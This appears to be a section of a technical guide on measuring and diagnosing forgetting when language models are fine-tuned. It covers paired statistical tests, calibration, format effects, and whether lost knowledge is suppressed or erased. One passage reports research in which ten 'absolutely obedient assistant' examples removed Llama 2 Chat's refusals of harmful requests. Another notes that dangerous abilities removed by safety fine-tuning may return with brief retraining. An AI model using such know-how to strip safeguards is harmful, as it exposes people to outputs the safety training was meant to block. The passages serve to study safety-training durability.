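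When a model writes out its answers, the scoring program may also fail to read some of them. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), the starting model gave no readable verdict on 281 of 750 fact-checking claims, while the fine-tuned model always gave one. When each model was scored only on its own readable verdicts, the fine-tuned model appeared 2.1 points less accurate. On the 469 claims that both models answered, the gap was 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

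Fine-tuning can also hide a loss of knowledge by teaching the model to answer in the right format. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.8 billion weights gave unreadable answers to 19.1% of questions on Bangla law exams before fine-tuning and to 0.8% afterwards. A rise in accuracy could come entirely from having fewer unreadable answers. The rate of unreadable answers should therefore appear next to the model's score both before and after fine-tuning.

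Lowering numerical precision can reduce a model's accuracy without any training. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. Anyone who compares a 16-bit starting model with a 4-bit fine-tuned one would wrongly attribute that drop to the fine-tuning.

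If a model can reason before answering, the tester should use the same reasoning setting before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, up to three quarters of it harmful, and found no effect on its answers as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. If users will be able to change this setting, the tester should compare the two models with reasoning on and again with it off.

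### Scoring the models

It is worth scoring the starting model twice, because any difference between the two runs is noise in the measurement. Kaplan calls this a null test. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. In the second run, the model missed 163 questions it had answered correctly in the first, and correctly answered 168 it had missed. The cause is rounding error, which can change the choice of a word even when the software always picks the most probable one. These changes occurred only on the two benchmarks where the model writes out its answers, not on the four multiple-choice benchmarks. But when they moved the model to a different type of graphics card, 1.5% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, also flipped between correct and incorrect.

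Scoring several checkpoints can reveal an earlier one that had learned the new task with less forgetting. But Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that all the checkpoints answer the same questions, so even a smooth curve across checkpoints can't show how the result would change with a different, equally good set.

Averaging results over several checkpoints can reduce noise. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each run, and 3.5 when he averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. However, this average describes a stretch of training, not the single checkpoint that a company will release. Picking the checkpoint with the best retention score favours lucky results, so the final comparison should use items that weren't used to pick it.

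For every item, the tester should save the raw log-probability of each option before any rescaling. For ARC-Challenge, that is fewer than 5,000 numbers per model. The tester can then calculate accuracy, NLL, margins and flips from these numbers without running the models again.

### The standard error of accuracy

Even a carefully run test asks only some of the questions it could have asked. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary between equally good sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an accuracy of $a$ on $n$ independent items:

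$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 55% on the 1,172 items of ARC-Challenge has a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the score. On a subset of 100 items, the standard error is 5 points.

Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so much of the variation cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. This makes the standard error of the difference smaller than if the models had answered different questions. With different questions, it would be $\sqrt{2} \times 1.45$, or about 2.05 points, and only a difference of more than 4 points would stand out from chance. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, standard errors that accounted for this cancellation were between 18% and 91% as large as those that did not.

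The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which is false when several questions share a passage or when one question appears in several languages. Miller calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. For tests like this, the tester should use a clustered standard error, which assumes that the passages are independent but the questions within each passage may not be.

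### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results in 1947. It ignores the items that both models get right and those that both get wrong, because these items give no information about which model is better. If $b$ is the number of correct answers lost and $c$ the number gained, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and $z$ will be between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. Their version is one-sided. It tests only for losses, which makes it more sensitive to them. They provide code that applies it to results from the LM Evaluation Harness.

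Their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show why the balance of losses and gains matters more than the number of flips. The $p$-value is the probability of getting at least this many losses among that number of flips if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Change to the model or its setup | Lost | Gained | Items flipped | Change in accuracy | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
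| One graphics card instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 points | 0.56 |
| Different type of graphics card | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same number of flips, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues use this to criticise Dutta and colleagues' recommendation to judge compressed models by their flips. They note that flips occur even when the model is unchanged, so there is no natural threshold above which flips indicate damage.

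With this many items, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (453 answers lost and 395 gained, $p = 0.025$). This is their weakest positive result. They ran three versions of the test on each model and counted a loss if any of the three $p$-values fell below 0.05, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

Of the three versions, one pools all the items and is the most sensitive when the damage is spread across benchmarks. Another uses the benchmark with the clearest loss, which is better when only one ability has suffered. The third combines the benchmarks' separate $p$-values and falls between the other two. Narrow fine-tuning often damages some abilities and improves others, so pooling alone could miss a serious loss. A tester who looks at every benchmark separately should correct for the number of comparisons.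 *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* corrected its 36 comparisons with the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### A worked example with 1,172 items

In this invented example, a model answers 645 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions correctly (55.0%) before fine-tuning and 633 (54.0%) after.

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
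|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 575 | 70 |
| Starting model wrong | 58 | 469 |

The model lost 70 correct answers and gained 58, a net loss of 12 answers or 1.0 point. McNemar's formula gives

$$z = \frac{70-58}{\sqrt{70+58}} = \frac{12}{11.3} \approx 1.06$$

The exact one-sided $p$-value is about 0.17, so two equally accurate models would produce a result like this about one time in six. The standard error of the paired difference is

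$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.96 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.9 points.

If the tester had set a limit of 2 points on the loss, this result would not show whether the loss was within it. The whole interval would have to lie below 2 points to show that the loss is within the limit, or above 2 points to show that it exceeds the limit. Finding no significant difference would not justify reporting that fine-tuning caused no loss.

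The tester can also work out how many items would settle the question. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true average change of $\delta$, Miller's formula gives approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two models' scores on one item. For accuracy, the variance of $d$ is close to the share of items that flip, here 10.9%. Detecting a loss of 1 point would take about 8,600 items, more than seven times as many as ARC-Challenge has. With 100 items and the same flip rate, the test would reliably detect only losses of about 9 points or more.

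*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) notes that the precision of a paired comparison depends on how many predictions change. A given net loss is harder to detect when more predictions change, because random gains and losses add noise. If the model in the example had lost 12 answers and gained none, the net loss would still be 1.0 point, but the evidence of damage would be much stronger.

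### The paired test for NLL

The same 1,172 items can give a much clearer result when the tester compares likelihoods. For each item, let $d_i$ be the fine-tuned model's NLL minus the starting model's. With $\bar{d}$ for the average of these differences and $s$ for their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the mean NLL in the invented example rises by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.6 across items. The standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{1172}$, or 0.0175, and $t$ is about 4.6. If fine-tuning had no average effect, a value this far from zero would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.046 to 0.114, which corresponds to a fall of 4% to 11% in the geometric mean probability of the correct answer.

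The two results are consistent. The NLL result is strong evidence that correct answers became less likely on average, but the accuracy result does not establish whether the model now gets fewer questions right. The rise of 0.08 in NLL could also come from a change in confidence or answer format, so it does not prove that the model has lost knowledge.

NLL is more sensitive here because it uses every item, whereas McNemar's test uses only 128. By Miller's formula, about 440 items would be enough to detect a rise of 0.08 with this standard deviation. The numbers in this example are invented, but Kübler and colleagues found a similar advantage for graded scores in a real test. They measured how much a 4-bit model's written answers overlapped with correct ones. The $p$-value was 0.00001 with the full scores and 0.042 when they reduced each score to a pass or a fail.

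For small tests, or when a few differences are very large, they recommend a permutation test instead of the $t$ formula. The computer flips the sign of each $d_i$ at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many thousands of times. The $p$-value is the share of averages, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Both tests measure only the uncertainty from the choice of items. They compare two particular sets of weights, and a second fine-tuning run with a different random seed might do more or less damage. The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. Kaplan cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. At the upper end of that range, the $t$ of 4.6 would shrink to about 1.8. Scoring by log-probabilities avoids some sources of error, such as random sampling of words and mistakes by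 an AI grader, but repeating the comparison with a second prompt is still an easy precaution.

When a model has to write out its reasoning, the tester can't use the log-probability of a listed option as the score and may need to sample several answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The tester must average the scores for each question before running the significance test, because counting the answers as separate items would make the $p$-value smaller with every repetition, even if the repetitions were identical. Miller advises against making the model's word choices less random just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

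### Why the mean needs company

A few correct answers with very low probability can dominate a mean NLL. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its NLL rises by 4.6, although the model was almost certainly wrong on that item both times. A fall from 0.70 to 0.40 raises the NLL by only 0.56.

The next table shows two invented sets of changes that both match the worked example. In the first, the changes form a bell curve around a small average rise. In the second, 20 correct answers become 100 times less likely and nothing else changes.

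| | Small shifts on all items | Large drops on 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in NLL | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Median rise | 0.08 | 0 |
| Share of items with a higher NLL | 55% | 1.7% |

The mean and standard deviation are the same to the precision shown, and $t$ is about 4.5 or 4.6 in both cases, so the test does not distinguish them. The median does, but reporting it alone would hide the damage in the second case. The tester should plot the changes for all items and read the questions with the largest changes. If the 20 questions are all about chemistry, the model may have lost knowledge in that area. If their correct options all contain an unusual symbol, a formatting problem is more likely.

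Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that rarely flip, which let them cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping at least 85% of the flips in two tests. This saves time if only accuracy matters, but it would be a mistake for NLL, because questions that a model answers with a wide margin are where its confidence can fall furthest before accuracy changes.

### What to report

| Item | Details |
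|---|---|
| Setup | Model versions, test items, prompts, chat template, scoring rule, precision, hardware and software |
| Limits | The tolerated loss for each ability, and when the tester set it |
| Null test | Flips and change in NLL when scoring the starting model twice |
| Target task | Performance before and after fine-tuning |
| Accuracy | Both scores, the number of items, and the paired difference with its 95% interval |
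| Flips | Answers lost and gained, as separate numbers, with the result of McNemar's test |
| NLL of the correct answer | Type of probability, mean change with its 95% interval, median change, and the spread across items |
| Written answers | Share of unreadable or cut-off answers for each model, and the number of samples per question |

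## How to tell lost knowledge from changes in confidence or format

The main objection to NLL is that it can rise when a model has lost no knowledge. Fine-tuning may have made the model more confident in the same answers, both right and wrong, or taught it to begin its replies in a way the scoring software does not expect. Even when a model fails questions it used to get right, its weights may still hold the answers. These explanations imply different test results, so a tester can check them one at a time, starting with confidence and format because those checks mostly need only the log-probabilities from the original runs.

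### Changes in confidence

Suppose a model answers two four-option questions. On each, it gives its top choice a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. Its top choice is right on one question and wrong on the other. Fine-tuning then doubles every log-score and changes nothing else.

| | Starting model | Log-scores doubled | Either model at its best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.70 | 0.942 | 0.50 |
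| Each other option | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.167 |
| NLL, question answered rightly | 0.357 | 0.059 | 0.693 |
| NLL, question answered wrongly | 2.303 | 3.951 | 1.792 |
| Mean NLL | 1.33 | 2.01 | 1.24 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two models choose the same answers, so the rise in mean NLL from 1.33 to 2.01 reflects overconfidence rather than forgetting. The fine-tuned model gives a probability of 94% to answers that are right half the time. If it were well calibrated, those answers would be right about 94% of the time.

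Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error. It divides every option's log-score $s_i$ by one positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. (For answers of several tokens, this holds if the tester divides each option's total score by the temperature. Rescaling the model's output at every token can change the order.) In the example, a temperature of 2 exactly reverses the doubling. A tester would not know that number in advance, so they would look for the temperature that gives each model its lowest mean NLL, which is 1.77 for the starting model and 3.54 for the fine-tuned one. At these temperatures, both models give their first choice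 a probability of 0.50, which matches their accuracy, and both have a mean NLL of 1.24, so the apparent forgetting disappears.

Doubling the scores would lower the mean NLL if the model were right on more than about 85% of questions like these, and raise it if the model were right on fewer. A fine-tuned model could therefore appear to have forgotten hard material and improved on easy material when only its confidence had changed.

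Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that late in the training of an image classifier with 100 categories, its NLL on test images got worse while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%. They argue that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further mainly by becoming more confident. The same reasoning applies to SFT, whose loss keeps falling until every token of the example responses has a probability of 1.

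Guo and colleagues measure the problem with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Instruction tuning often raises both a language model's accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The instruction-tuned versions were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. The largest change was in Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy rose from 49.5% to 57.0% and whose ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38. Using the chat template added another 2.7 points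 of ECE on average.

These models were already overconfident before any narrow fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning could raise or lower their confidence. In the Arabic experiment described earlier, LoRA made the answer probabilities more spread out. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 12 confidence measures in six models on three datasets, before and after SFT, and found that calibration often changed substantially. It also changed during training, and a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. A temperature fitted to one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next.

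Nor can a tester fit one temperature and use it for every benchmark. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a temperature that suits one dataset often fails on another. The check for confidence is therefore specific to each model and benchmark:

1. Split the benchmark's items into two random halves.
2. On one half, find the temperature that gives the lowest mean option-normalised NLL, separately for each model.
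3. On the other half, apply those temperatures and compare the two models with the paired test for NLL.

If the rise in NLL disappears, a general change in confidence is enough to explain it. If most of the rise remains, the fine-tuned model has become worse at distinguishing right options from wrong ones, or its confidence has changed by different amounts on different items. Fitting a separate temperature for each subject can help separate these two cases, but only with enough questions per subject. With only a handful, the temperatures would start to fit noise.

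This check can miss shrinking margins. In the earlier example, the correct option fell from 0.70 to 0.40 while each wrong option rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and a temperature of 0.36 restores the original probabilities. If every item on a test changed this way, temperature scaling would remove the whole rise in NLL, even though the margins had shrunk to about a third of their original size. The margins before rescaling therefore also matter to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model again.

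### Changes in format

A change in format can also raise the NLL. The two-term split described earlier separates the part of the rise that comes from probability leaving the listed options ($-\ln T$) from the part that comes from a higher option-normalised NLL. In the invented example with 1,172 items, the mean NLL rose by 0.08. If 0.07 of that came from $-\ln T$, the model would be nearly as good as before at choosing between the options. The tester can then check which tokens gained the probability. If they are line breaks or the openings of ordinary sentences, a prompt with a few solved examples may get the model to answer with option letters again.

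A mismatch in format can also disturb the ranking of the options, which the split alone would not reveal. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. They tested it on 10,000 headlines, both by having the model write out a label and by computing the likelihood of all 35 labels and taking the highest as the answer.

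| | Starting model | Trained on labels alone | Trained on labels that followed reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label correct | 77.3% | 80–81% | about 76% |
| Top-ranked label correct | 52.6% | 80–84% | about 57% |
| NLL of the correct label | 5.70 | 0.48–0.85 | about 4.5 |

Training on labels alone improved accuracy by 27 to 32 points when measured by ranking the labels by likelihood, but by about 3 points when measured on the labels the model wrote. The starting model could already sort most of the headlines, but scoring by likelihood did not show this. The geometric mean probability of the correct label rose from 0.3% to between 43% and 62%, and much of that rise must come from the model learning to give a bare label straight after the prompt.

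The last column supports this reading. These models were also trained only to predict the label, but a passage of reasoning came before the label in their training examples. The test prompt had no such passage, and the NLL stayed close to its starting value. Here fine-tuning moved the model towards the form that the software expected. Fine-tuning that moves a model away from that form could presumably raise the NLL by several units with little loss of ability, so a tester who sees a large rise should also grade some written answers.

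The same models kept their scores on MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA and IFEval. This is weak evidence that LoRA is safe, because Ashkboos and colleagues searched through 432 training runs and reported the five settings that beat the starting model on every test, including these three.

Sometimes the model still answers with a letter, but nearly always the same one. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed Qwen3.5-0.8B until each weight in its main layers had one of three values. The compressed model answered "A" to 13,852 of 14,042 MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 22.97%, roughly the share of questions for which A is correct. The total probability of the four letters could be normal in such a case, so the tester also needs to count how often each model picks each letter.

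A model that always answers "A" might still contain the knowledge being tested. Malik and colleagues first tried scoring the text of each option instead of its letter, which gave 27.3%. But the original model, which got 44.7% by letter, scored only 27.0% by this method, little better than guessing, so the test could not show whether knowledge had been lost.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on 8,000 other questions to predict the correct letter from the numbers in the model's last layer. The probe found the right answer to 43.8% of the test questions in the original model but only 26.7% in the compressed one, no better than the 26.9% from always choosing D, the most common correct letter. Supervised fine-tuning of the compressed model later halved the number of "A" answers, but accuracy reached only 24.3%. The compressed model's tendency to answer "A" was a format failure,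 but the model had also lost most of the knowledge needed to answer the questions.

This evidence is not conclusive, since a linear probe on the last layer can miss information that the model stores elsewhere or in a more complicated form. The damage also came from compression, and narrow fine-tuning may rarely cause damage so extreme. The same precautions still apply to fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues compare each accuracy with the score for always giving the most common answer. Their model scored a seemingly respectable 62.7% on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, by giving the same answer every time. They also report balanced accuracy, which groups questions by their correct answer and averages the accuracies of the groups, so giving the same answer to every four-option question scores exactly 25%.

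When the preference for a letter is milder, the tester can rotate the options so that each appears under every letter, then average the results. The tester can also use the extended form of temperature scaling that Jin and colleagues describe, which adds a fitted constant to each option's score. If four constants, one per letter, restore most of the lost accuracy on held-out items, the model can still distinguish the options and has only become biased toward a letter.

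### Suppressed or erased

If a rise in NLL remains after these checks, the model has become worse at picking out correct answers in this kind of test, though the knowledge may still be in its weights.

The easiest way to check whether a model has lost a fact is to test it in another format. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in a row. They tested general knowledge in two formats: plain text to complete, such as "The capital city of Japan is" (answer: "Tokyo"), and an instruction to choose from a numbered list. After the six tasks, average accuracy had fallen by 10.2 points in the instruction format but risen by 1.9 points in plain text. The model still had the facts but had become worse at following the instruction to choose one.

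Solved examples in the prompt often repair a format problem, but here they lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by a further 14.7 points. Adding an "instruction vector" to the fine-tuned model's activity recovered performance without retraining. Jiang and colleagues built this vector by averaging the activity of ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) while the starting model processed examples of a task. All of these results come from a single model, and the size of the original drop is less certain. For what appears to be the same training, the paper's main results show general accuracy falling by about 4 points, from 52.8% to 48.7%.

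Another approach is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the ability returns. But a model that sees the lost facts again may relearn them rather than recover them. To solve this problem, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

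They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. After retraining, the copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. These scores required the full answer to be correct, a stricter test than the one that produced the 10%, which checked only the first token. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to produce answers the model still stored.

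They found a similar collapse and recovery in the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat. After training on ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient assistant, the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem far too few to teach refusal from scratch, though these refusals resembled the test more closely than the biography examples did.

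A tester can use this method by retraining the model on one part of an old task and testing it on another part with different facts. The starting model should get the same extra training, because some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice. A recovered ability is more informative than one that does not return, which might have needed more training data or a different kind of data.

### When suppression turns into erasure

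Longer fine-tuning makes recovery less likely. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on the Alpaca instructions for ten epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they copied the model and trained the copy once on ordinary web text, using as many tokens as one epoch of instructions. They wanted to restore the model's familiarity with plain text without teaching it new facts, so they chose passages that Llama already predicted well and had therefore probably seen.

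For the first few epochs, this brought ARC and MMLU scores back to the base model's level or above. From about the fourth epoch in the 7B model and the second in the 13B model, it still raised the scores, but not to that level. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses "pseudo forgetting" and the later ones "actual forgetting". Total probability on the answer letters rose above 95% within a few steps and stayed there, so format does not explain the later decline. The model's probabilities also became increasingly concentrated, and they suggest that overconfidence contributed to the actual forgetting. Their only evidence is that the two happened at the same time. The differences were also small, with all of the 7B model's MMLU scores between about 41% and 47%.

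Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the two stages in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude longer.

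In these experiments, the NLL of the deleted rules alone would have made the models seem to be losing knowledge that they were still using. The loss on sequences built from deleted rules began to rise almost at once. But when a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence and the next token followed a permitted one, the models still predicted that token almost as well as possible. This means they could still interpret the deleted rules in context, even though they no longer generated them.

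Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the fast change to a consistent push from the training data and the slow one to accumulated random movement. With the Adam optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps in the same direction the weight has moved by about $\eta t$, and after $t$ steps in random directions by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance $D$ is therefore

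$$t_{\text{suppress}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should delay suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. Their measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions.

They saw the same sequence in an eight-layer model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. If French text returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered French immediately, but after that it relearned the language much less easily. They also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on particular formatting habits in code, and there the pattern appeared only "in limited cases". It is still unknown how many steps a large instruction-tuned model can train before suppression turns into erasure.

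Training on new facts can also cause a temporary drop in recall of old ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose recall of old facts collapsed, recovered while it trained only on new facts, and then declined for good. The paper traces the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. A single early checkpoint might therefore fall in a temporary dip, which is another reason to score several.

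### Mathematics lost and recovered

Suppression can also affect how a model reasons, and multiple-choice tests may miss it. In experiments from May 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune open models on responses that a different model had written to everyday chat prompts (off-model SFT). The models mostly kept their MMLU accuracy and their ability to follow instructions, but some did much worse on competition mathematics, which requires long written solutions. Qwen models lost ability even when the training responses came from stronger models, so imitation of a weaker model does not fully explain the loss. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

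A small amount of further training usually reversed most of the loss. The researchers trained each model on ordinary chat responses it had generated before the damage, which were not chosen to resemble the mathematics tests. Performance also improved without retraining when they started the model's solution with some text from the earlier version of the model. They tentatively conclude that the models had picked up a style of reasoning that they were bad at using.

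Recovery was not always complete. With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen model came closer to the original but didn't match it. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models recovered fully with their own earlier responses, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly. Each test had just 200 problems, so small differences are unreliable. If a model's long solutions get worse after fine-tuning, starting it off with its working from before fine-tuning is a quick way to check whether it still has the skill.

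### Why recoverable damage matters

People who use a model see its current replies, not what its weights could produce after repair. If a fine-tuned assistant gives a patient a wrong answer about a medicine, it doesn't help the patient that ten more training examples would have fixed it. Most users of a hosted model can't retrain it. For a developer, repair means another round of fine-tuning, which may weaken the new skill and requires running all the tests again.

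Overconfidence also does harm, even when fine-tuning leaves every answer unchanged. If a company sends answers with a probability below 0.80 to a human reviewer, then in the two-question example the reviewer would see both of the starting model's answers but neither of the fine-tuned model's, and the wrong one would reach the customer. A temperature fitted to the company's own questions would prevent this, but only if the running system applies it.

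Recoverability also matters when a developer fine-tunes a model to stop it from doing something dangerous. A test of the model's replies may suggest complete success, but Luo, Lee and colleagues note that the ability may still be in the weights, where a little more training could bring it back.

The diagnosis still matters because each problem calls for a different fix. A better prompt may be enough to fix a format problem, and fitting a temperature may be enough to correct overconfidence. Brief retraining may restore suppressed abilities, but if abilities have been erased, it is usually safest to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train differently. The next table lists the patterns a tester is likely to see.

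| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| NLL rises, accuracy holds, and a fitted temperature removes the rise on held-out items | Change in confidence | Refit on each benchmark; check whether the margins have shrunk |
| $-\ln T$ rises and option-normalised NLL holds | Replies now begin in a different form | Look at which tokens gained probability; add solved examples; grade written answers |
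| Ranked accuracy falls and written accuracy holds | Mismatch between the scoring prompt and the model's usual replies | Repeat with a prompt closer to normal use, for both models |
| One letter dominates the answers | Letter preference, possibly hiding lost knowledge | Rotate the options; score answer text if the starting model does well on it; train a probe |
| Option-normalised NLL rises even after temperature scaling | Knowledge suppressed or erased, or uneven changes in confidence | Read the items with the largest rises; ask for the same facts as plain text |
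| Plain-text recall holds and instruction-form accuracy falls | Weaker instruction following | Retrain briefly on other instructions, then test on held-out items |
| Multiple-choice scores hold and long written solutions get worse | Changed reasoning style, or lost reasoning ability | Start solutions with the starting model's text; retrain briefly on its earlier responses |
| Brief retraining restores held-out facts, and gives the starting model no similar gain | Suppressed knowledge | Check that the new skill survived the repair |
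| Brief retraining restores little | Probably erased knowledge | Try longer or different retraining; repeat the test on an earlier checkpoint |

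## Training on demonstrations or on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually off-policy, meaning the model trains on a fixed set of responses, typically demonstrations from people or another model. In on-policy training, the model writes new responses as it learns, and each update depends on how good those responses are. Papers from 2025 and early 2026 reported that on-policy training causes far less forgetting. Later experiments trace much of that difference to the learning rates and batch sizes that researchers had chosen for SFT.

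### Forward and reverse KL

The most common on-policy method is reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score responses but no demonstrations. Most of the studies here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current model, scores each one for correctness, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

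Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, describe SFT and reinforcement learning as two ways of reducing the KL divergence between the model, $\pi_\theta$, and a target distribution, $\pi^*$. For SFT, the target is the distribution that produced the demonstrations, and the average loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi^*)$$

As before, the entropy $H$ does not depend on the model's weights, so training reduces only the KL term. This term is the forward KL because the target is its first argument.

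Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward $r$, often minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best possible model under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

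Substituting this target into the objective gives

$$J(\theta) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the weights either, maximising the reward means minimising the reverse KL, which has the model first.

Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The target then raises the probability of each correct response relative to each wrong one by a factor of about 7.4. If the starting model is right 20% of the time, the target is right 65% of the time. The relative probabilities among correct responses stay the same as in the starting model. By contrast, an SFT target comes from whoever wrote the demonstrations and doesn't depend on the starting model.

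The two directions penalise different mistakes. In this invented example, the target gives responses A and B a probability of 0.49 each and a poor response, C, a probability of 0.02. One model spreads its probability evenly, and the other puts almost all of it on A.

| | A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Even model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
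| Concentrated model | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

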